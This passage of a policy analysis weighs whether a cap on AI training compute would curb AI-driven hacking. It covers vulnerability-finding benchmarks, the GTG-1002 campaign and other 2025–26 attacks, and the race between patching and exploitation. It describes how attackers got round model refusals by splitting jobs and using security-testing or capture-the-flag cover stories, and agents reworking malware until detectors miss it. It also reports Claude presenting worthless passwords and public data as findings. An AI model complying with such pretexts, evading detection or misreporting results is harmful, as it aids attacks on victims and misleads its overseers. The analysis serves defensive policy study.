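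A weaker model can make up some of the difference by using more tokens. In Provos's system, GLM 5.1 used about 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with roughly 10 million for Anthropic's models. GLM's tokens were cheap enough that an investigation cost about as much as one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($30) and much less than one with Opus 4.6 ($150).

The effect of many attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

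P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a 1% chance of success on each would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. More attempts also don't help with tasks the model can never solve. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the retrained gpt-oss's results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

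An attacker with a private copy of the target can feasibly make hundreds of attempts. Nobody notices if a model fails 366 times to break a program on the attacker's own computer. On someone else's network, each failure might set off an alarm. If each attempt had a 2% chance of setting one off, 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one. Inference compute therefore substitutes for skill better in finding vulnerabilities and building exploits than in carrying out an intrusion.

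With heavy spending on inference, AI agents already find flaws in difficult targets. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave agents twelve components from the core of Windows without their source code. The agents found bugs in all twelve over 204 runs, which used 4,119 hours of agent time and $53,500 in tokens. An average run lasted about 20 hours and cost $262, which a small criminal group could afford.

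Spending also makes it harder to judge what larger models contribute. Epoch AI found that after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

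### Small models and the flaws Mythos Preview found

The security company AISLE tested this possibility. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, took two flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to eight much cheaper models, most of them open-weight. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

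The FreeBSD flaw is a missing length check, much like the one in the invented program that stores visitors' names. The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on integer wraparound, was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the full chain, and another model classified the code as secure.

A perfect detection score also means little if a model calls everything vulnerable. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b correctly called the code safe every time. Three of the others reported a vulnerability every time, which in real use would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms.

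The main objection is that Fort had done the hardest part of the search. The models received the right function from an entire operating system and some explanation of what it did. For the OpenBSD flaw, the question even included an instruction to think about wraparound. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing (attacking systems with their owners' permission), calls these very detailed hints. It also notes that AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial reason to play down the importance of Anthropic's model.

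Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the hints mattered. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None of the models found the flaws reliably, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

Results were much better when Semgrep narrowed the task to the single faulty function. All three closed models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and the open-weight Qwen 3.6-plus usually did too. The penetration tester's review says the models "still mostly failed" at this stage, which is fair for the OpenBSD flaw but not for the FreeBSD one. The experiment confirms that finding the faulty function is a large part of the difficulty, including for stronger models.

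AISLE replied by automating the search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model write a short briefing on each file, look for flaws in the file and then review its own findings. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three tests and did not report it once it was fixed. Stronger models had failed with Semgrep's plain instruction, so the scaffold seems to have made a real difference. However, the scanner's instructions were tuned for this general type of flaw, and Fort does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

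Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. All the experiments together cost less than $100. The scan produced hundreds of possible flaws. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and reported several. FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of these. Another flaw, a 26-year-old memory error, may have security consequences.

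This largely answers the objection about selected passages. A cheap model can search a whole operating system by reading every file, and a human expert can check a few dozen candidates. But stronger tools and people were still needed to separate the real flaws from the false ones. Fort also concedes that none of the models he tested could find some of the flaws AISLE had previously discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

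Later comparisons are less informative about small models. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort credits AISLE and Anthropic with three publicly catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. AISLE uses a range of models, so this compares the two companies' whole systems. In curl, earlier AI tools led to more bug fixes than Mythos Preview did. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that this was natural because the first tools had more and easier bugs to find.

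### Which skills a ceiling could still hold back

A ceiling can no longer keep AI from discovering vulnerabilities. Small open-weight models can find many ordinary flaws with a good scaffold and enough tokens, and attackers can run them privately for as long as they like. Larger models probably still have an advantage with subtle flaws such as the one in OpenBSD. A ceiling might delay further progress on those, but attackers could still find a very large number of simpler ones.

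Building exploits is more likely to require a frontier model, at least for well-protected software. Fort asked his small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible answers, but he did not have them build or test anything. He accepts that this stage may depend more on frontier models. According to the penetration tester's review, Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 ExploitBench cases and GPT-5.5 in only one or two, although the two models performed similarly on most other hacking tests. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which tests agents on long browser-security tasks, recorded so few successes by open-weight models that it excluded those models from its comparison of time and tokens per task.

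This advantage is already shrinking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, kept most of its gains in exploit building without the security material. Exploit builders can also work on private copies of their targets and retry as often as they can afford. A ceiling could therefore delay only exploits that today's open-weight models can't build, and the delay might be short.

How much a ceiling can protect against intrusions depends on the victim. Given K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's ranges, a ceiling comes too late to protect organisations with ordinary security and nobody watching the network. But on a closely watched network, an attacker can't fail hundreds of times without being noticed. A scaffold can help a weak model plan and keep notes, but the model still has to get most steps right the first time. That reliability has mostly come from better models, so a low ceiling might preserve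 some protection for closely watched networks, though few tests have included active defenders.

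## What the AI-run espionage campaigns reported in 2025 show

Tests measure what a model can do when the testers want it to succeed. Reported attacks are messier evidence, but they involve real victims and attackers who had other tools available. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which its own model did most of the hands-on hacking. The campaign supports a compute ceiling only if the attackers needed a model that the ceiling would have prohibited. Such a ceiling would have had to be below the training compute of the largest models of mid-2025, perhaps far below.

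### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it traced the operation, banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations.

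The attackers built a scaffold that divided each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own. The attackers also told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with a defensive test. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At peak activity, it made several requests per second.

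Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions. People chose the targets and decided when to start attacking a system, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

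The model was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. It published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which companies that report on hackers usually include so that others can search their own networks for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made this complaint in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. A specialist who writes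 as djnn criticized the missing evidence more harshly, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. That may have helped those organisations, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

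Anthropic agrees with Beaumont about the tools. It says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and wrote custom code mainly to connect that software to Claude. The company worries that other groups could copy the method. The reliance on open-source software also means that much of the attackers' capability came from tools that no limit on AI training would affect.

The 80 to 90% figure is harder to assess. Anthropic says it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. If the figure measured working time, the example above would put the human share at around 3 or 4%, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic reports. If it measured requests, it would exaggerate the model's contribution, because software may make hundreds of requests to carry out one human decision. Klein told CyberScoop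 that people had built the scaffold and that this was the hardest part of the system. It is unclear whether the percentage includes that work.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. For anyone considering a ceiling, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because a ceiling could have prevented only the part of the attack that depended on the model.

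The attribution to China also comes from Anthropic alone. Klein said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and that their targets would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

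Some critics accused Anthropic of ulterior motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt" in a post that heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells AI and its report recommends using AI for defence. LeCun's employer had published open-weight models, so he was not neutral either. The Stack also reports that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had to retreat from a claim about the company's Opus model after an outside researcher showed that the model appeared to have invented both a bug and its patch.

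TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things the models refused to do for everyone else. Google's experience suggests he overestimated how hard it was to get around refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it gave useful help when the hacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition.

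Later reports from other companies and a government describe similar attacks, which makes Anthropic's general account easier to believe. These reports do not confirm the percentage or the link to China. A ceiling on training compute would apply equally to models that spies and criminals use, so the case for a ceiling depends little on who was responsible for the attacks.

### Other attacks reported in 2025

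Three months before it disclosed GTG-1002, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude scanned for ways in, collected passwords, helped disguise malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

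The criminal still directed the operation, giving the model standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic thinks one person could have done the same by hand, but it would have taken longer and been harder. That difference may determine whether this kind of crime happens at all, because a small charity or clinic may be worth attacking if it takes a skilled hacker an hour but not if it takes a week.

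In the same report, Anthropic describes people with little technical skill using AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. Such cases are better evidence of AI's effect than an attack by an intelligence agency with trained staff.

In June 2025, Google found a Russian state group, APT28, using AI in a much simpler way. The group was attacking Ukraine with malware that queried a language model during the attack. The model returned Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents, and the malware ran them without checking them. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

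The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open-weight model for programming. A programmer could have written the same commands into the software in advance, so APT28 hardly needed AI to steal the files. Google also found a program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. That program was still experimental and could not break into anything.

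Most of the other attackers Google described used AI as an assistant to help write deceptive emails, research targets or explain unfamiliar cloud systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes their gains from AI in late 2025 as improvements in productivity. Using AI also exposed some attackers. An Iranian group, for example, pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its operations.

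### How attacks changed in 2026

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had attacked an Asian government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a day later that attackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that in four days, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to other targets, including Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies.

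The headline of SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) goes further than the evidence, since the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at Semgrep, likewise said in AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) that a capable person had still chosen the target and set the objective.

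The agents got in through familiar weaknesses, such as passwords based on employee numbers and test interfaces left open. They also searched sample code for unknown flaws but did not produce a working exploit. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says the agents "invented nothing new". Their main advantage was persistence. They could try many routes at once and change course when one failed.

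The attackers had also made progress on filtering out invented findings. Their scaffold tested results repeatedly before accepting them and discarded seven false alarms during the campaign, according to SecureWorld.

As with GTG-1002, much of the evidence comes from one company. Dream said it had recovered the attackers' working files but declined to share them with Reuters. The attackers' notes were in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan. Tenable thinks the culprit was most likely a contractor with state links or a patriotic hacker, though it considers direct state sponsorship almost as likely.

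In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 had to build. One branch of a criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media organisations across Europe.

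Evasion had improved too, at least against automated defences. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, the agents altered the software and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic warns that a capable attacker might now be able to do this faster than defenders can produce new detection rules.

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that the campaigns observed so far had exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Anthropic's September cases make that judgement partly out of date. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and used it to break into at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents search network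 equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several zero-days in a security product.

Other companies have reported similar campaigns. Trend Micro found that attackers with an AI agent had compromised six Mexican government bodies around the new year. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another operation. So such campaigns are not limited to Anthropic's customers, though each company decides which cases to publish.

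### Whether a ceiling would have prevented these attacks

A ceiling would have prevented an attack only if it had ruled out the model the attackers used, no permitted model could have replaced it, and people would not have carried out the attack without AI. For a ceiling near the frontier, none of the cases clearly meets all three conditions.

| Attack | Model | Ceiling needed to rule out the model | Likely substitute |
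|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude, version unknown | Perhaps below 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP | A larger team of hackers |
| Data extortion, 2025 | Claude, version unknown | Perhaps below 7.5 × 10^25 | A small gang, with fewer victims |
| APT28's program, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Almost certainly below 10^25 | Commands written in advance |
| Taiwan, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Skilled hackers working for longer |
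| Anthropic's cases, 2025–26 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Perhaps below 7.5 × 10^25 | Recent open-weight models, for many tasks |

7.5 × 10^25 is Vladimir Nesov's lower estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, whose early models were Anthropic's largest in mid-2025. Anthropic says only that GTG-1002 used Claude Code, which can also run smaller models. If the attackers used one of those, the ceiling would have needed to be even lower.

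A ceiling of 10^26, which Grok-3 had already passed by then, might therefore have allowed the model GTG-1002 used. If Nesov's earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 is right, that ceiling would have blocked the largest Claude models but perhaps not the smaller ones. In either case, to block the model, governments would have had to agree on a ceiling below the training compute of the largest existing models before Anthropic trained it.

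MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would probably have been low enough, since it is 1/75 of Nesov's lower estimate. At the rates of algorithmic progress used earlier, developers under that limit would have needed about two and a half to four years to produce an equally capable model. This is a substantial delay, but the limit would have required a general rollback of AI.

The model GTG-1002 used was also weak by later standards, since no model could finish even The Last Ones until 2026. GTG-1002 still got into real organisations by giving the model short tasks and having people check the results. A ceiling set to exclude models that can complete an intrusion alone would have allowed the model GTG-1002 used in the most famous AI-run intrusion campaign.

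It is less certain whether a weaker model could have done the job. According to Klein, hackers in March 2025 were still copying text to and from chatbots, and the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen came only that September. Better models probably contributed to this change, but so did Claude Code and the attackers' growing experience. Other models were also useful for attacks. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available version of ChatGPT.

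The hacker and researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would normally build its own system to avoid detection, and speculated that this one wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool the hackers could easily get. If so, Chinese and open-weight models were not yet as good for this work, which is evidence that restricting the strongest models could have made the campaign harder.

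That advantage has shrunk as open-weight models have improved. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that Hunt.io researchers discovered in June 2026. Its operators used both Claude Code and the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-pro against governments and financial firms. They evidently found DeepSeek useful, though it did not simply replace Claude.

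One person, probably based in Zhuhai, China, used a DeepSeek model with one of the agent programs from the Taiwan attack. Tenable reports that the agents searched for vulnerable systems without supervision, but the confirmed thefts came from attacks the operator carried out by hand. In this case, the open-weight system was good at finding targets but less clearly good at completing attacks.

Human hackers could have carried out GTG-1002's operation, though on a smaller scale. If the model did 80 to 90% of the labour, each person did the work of five to ten. Klein similarly guesses that the work would have needed about ten people. Without AI, the same staff might have attacked three to six organisations instead of 30. They would presumably have kept the most valuable targets, so the damage would have fallen by a smaller proportion than the number of victims. A state could also have hired more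 people.

Criminals and activists working alone have fewer alternatives. The extortionist could not easily have recruited a team of experts, and the activist might never have found the WordPress flaw. A compute ceiling low enough to deny them useful models would probably have prevented some attacks. But both used ordinary models that were already on sale, and account checks are most likely to stop users like these.

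If governments had reacted to the GTG-1002 report in November 2025 by banning any training run larger than those already completed, the attackers could have kept using the same Claude models with better scaffolds. Anthropic could also have trained the Opus models of 2026, if Nesov is right that they took less than 10^26 operations. Most of the attacks Anthropic reported in September 2026 would still have been possible.

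Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its largest models, Mythos and Fable. A ceiling on training compute near today's frontier would therefore not have blocked the models behind any of the cyberattacks it has reported. Attackers may still have a use for stronger models. Anthropic protects both models with special safeguards, and one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. If someone stole such a model, or a developer published an equally capable one, attacks could become considerably worse than those reported so far.

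Closed models may also be less important to attackers than the public record suggests. Anthropic and Google can see how people use their services, but no provider can see how an attacker uses an open-weight model on their own machines. Investigators learned about the Zhuhai operator because he had accidentally exposed his files, and about the Taiwan campaign because Dream recovered the attackers' archive. More careful attackers may already be using open-weight models without anyone knowing.

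## What defenders would lose under a ceiling

A ceiling would limit future models for defenders as well as attackers. Defenders would keep existing models, which already find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. They would lose the improvements that larger models might bring, such as fewer false alarms, better patches and a head start over attackers. The severity of that loss would depend on how quickly defenders can repair a flaw compared with how quickly attackers can exploit it.

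### The race between patching and exploitation

If a defender finds a flaw first, they normally report it in private to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the fix. An attacker who has a working exploit before a particular system is fixed can use it against that system.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think AI is making this comparison easier. They attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 to attackers quickly turning published flaws into attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five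 more groups were doing so within a week.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and this median covers only flaws that attackers went on to use. Meanwhile, organisations have become slower to install fixes. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which the median time to patch rose above the previous year's 32 days. In 31% of the breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw.

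A simple model shows why these delays matter. Suppose organisations update half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 32 days, except for a share s that nobody can ever update. The share still exposed t days after the fix appears is

E(t) = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/32)

| Attack begins | Exposed if every system can be updated | Exposed if 10% never can |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days after the fix | 92% | 93% |
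| 80 days after | 18% | 26% |
| 120 days after | 7% | 17% |

When every system can be updated, attackers who start on day 80 instead of day 120 find more than twice as many vulnerable systems. If they start on day 4, hardly anyone has installed the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal agencies three days to repair the most dangerous flaws (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*, on the German technology site KIberblick).

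Some systems never get the fix. The maker of an old router may have stopped supporting it, or a factory may be unable to stop a machine to update it. Attackers keep looking for such systems. In the first week of September 2026, they were still trying flaws catalogued in 2017 and 2018 against decoy computers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation. For a system that nobody can update, each newly published flaw mainly helps attackers, unless the owner replaces the system or cuts it off from the network.

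### What defenders gained from Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive work. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

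Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated the newer model as highly as elite human researchers, though it did not find any entirely new kinds of flaw. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because Mozilla controls the code and can write fixes itself and send them to users automatically.

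The partners' results, like the rise in serious vulnerabilities that Epoch AI found at organisations using the model, may partly reflect higher spending. A company that pays for ten times as much searching will find more flaws even with an older model. A fair test would run both models on the same code with the same budget. Mozilla's comparison used different versions of Firefox, and Anthropic does not say how much each search cost. However, the earlier search had probably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the later total more impressive.

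Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, whose code other AI tools had already searched. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that he saw "no evidence" that the model found issues to a more advanced degree than those tools. One unusually well-checked program isn't conclusive evidence, but it suggests that much of the gain elsewhere came from searching code that nobody had searched thoroughly before. Defenders could do a lot of that work with models they already have.

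Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in finding vulnerabilities are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Both would save maintainers time, but its severity ratings are still far from reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

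### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software makers and researchers list publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that most of the growth came after the spring, with 5,649 entries in April and 17,223 in November. High- and critical-severity entries rose from 1,245 in November 2025 to 7,995 a year later.

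This growth has other causes besides AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites organisations clearing backlogs and the growing amount of software, and more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. But VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing. Anthropic is credited with only 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5%. Many researchers and companies with other tools found the rest, so a ceiling that blocked only models as large as Mythos Preview might not have slowed the growth much.

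Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 of them new since early September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger contains another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

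The two sets of figures can be partly reconciled. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That number rose by 208 between early September and November, so repairs had not stalled as badly as VulnCheck's count implies. More than half of the 4,866 outstanding reports were also logged after late August, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public. Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

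Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had already fixed, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly.

The findings also have to be checked, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to do this. It now offers maintainers a free scanner and sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's review. By November, curl had assessed 25 of a batch of 34 such reports. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were low severity.

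Since October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read about these flaws before a fix exists, but Stenberg evidently thinks the extra help is worth the risk for minor flaws.

Companies that fix their own code have done better. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. The shortage is therefore worst in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the work. More reviewers or paid maintainers could relieve it without any new model.

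AI can also write patches, but current models are unreliable on hard cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. A patch passed only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did, and few passed. The models often blocked one route and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a poor guide to routine repairs, but the result suggests that models are currently much better at finding complex flaws than at fixing them.

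### How many of the flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws. By mid-November, VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation for 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4% of the year's total. The share was the same in the first half of the year, compared with 1.9% in the first half of 2025. Flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited, since VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061, or about 1.3%. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers.

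A steady share can still mean a growing problem, because the total has grown so quickly. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 80 a month. If its mid-November figure is comparable, attackers started exploiting about 190 more flaws each month after that.

Other counts rose less. CISA added 324 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Greig reports that Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. None of these counts measures damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single office and another against thousands of companies. They show that exploitation is increasing, though by most counts more slowly than discovery.

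### Whether attackers gain more from better models

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that attackers gain more than defenders, because many organisations have been safe mainly because of what it calls attacker scarcity. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, since the few people with that skill have more valuable targets. If AI makes expert work cheap, attackers can target the small company too. They can also focus on its weakest point, while the company has to protect everything and investigate every alarm.

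*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds an argument about cost. AI has so far helped defenders on balance, partly because automated security tools were cheap to run everywhere, but the best models now need a lot of computation for each task. The Windows searches described earlier cost an average of $262 per run. At that price, checking 500 programs once each would cost $131,000, while an attacker could pick the most promising program and pay for one run.

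Withers also expects attackers to benefit from unreliable models. A defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a payment system harms its own business, but an attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server may lose only the chance to exploit it.

These arguments are most convincing for weaknesses that each organisation has to fix for itself, such as reused passwords and badly configured networks. Shared software is different because its maker can search for flaws once and protect every customer who installs the fix. Old code also contains a limited number of flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through that code. If they are right, defenders face a dangerous period, after which widely used software could be much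 safer. New code will keep adding flaws, but developers can use the same models to check it before release.

Withers thinks the balance between attack and defence is "not predetermined" and that policy can shape it. His recommendations include funding AI research that favours defenders, testing models' hacking skills and improving security at AI companies. Irregular similarly argues that defenders can use AI to apply proven protections consistently, so that each layer makes further attacks less worthwhile. Both arguments imply that defenders who do nothing will fall further behind as models improve.

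### Whether a freeze would let defenders catch up

The case for a freeze is that people could repair the flaws they already know about before better models find many more. Suppose defenders find a particular flaw at an average rate of d times a year, attackers find it at a rate of a, and chance decides exactly when. Defenders find it first with probability d/(d + a). They then need R years to write and install a fix, and attackers fail to find the flaw in that time with probability e^(−aR). The probability that the fix arrives in time is

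P = d/(d + a) × e^(−aR)

Suppose that with today's models, defenders take six months on average to find the flaw, attackers take two years, and repair takes three months. Better models would let whoever has them search twice as fast.

| Situation | Fix arrives in time |
|---|---|
| A ceiling that everyone obeys | 71% |
| No ceiling; both sides search twice as fast | 62% |
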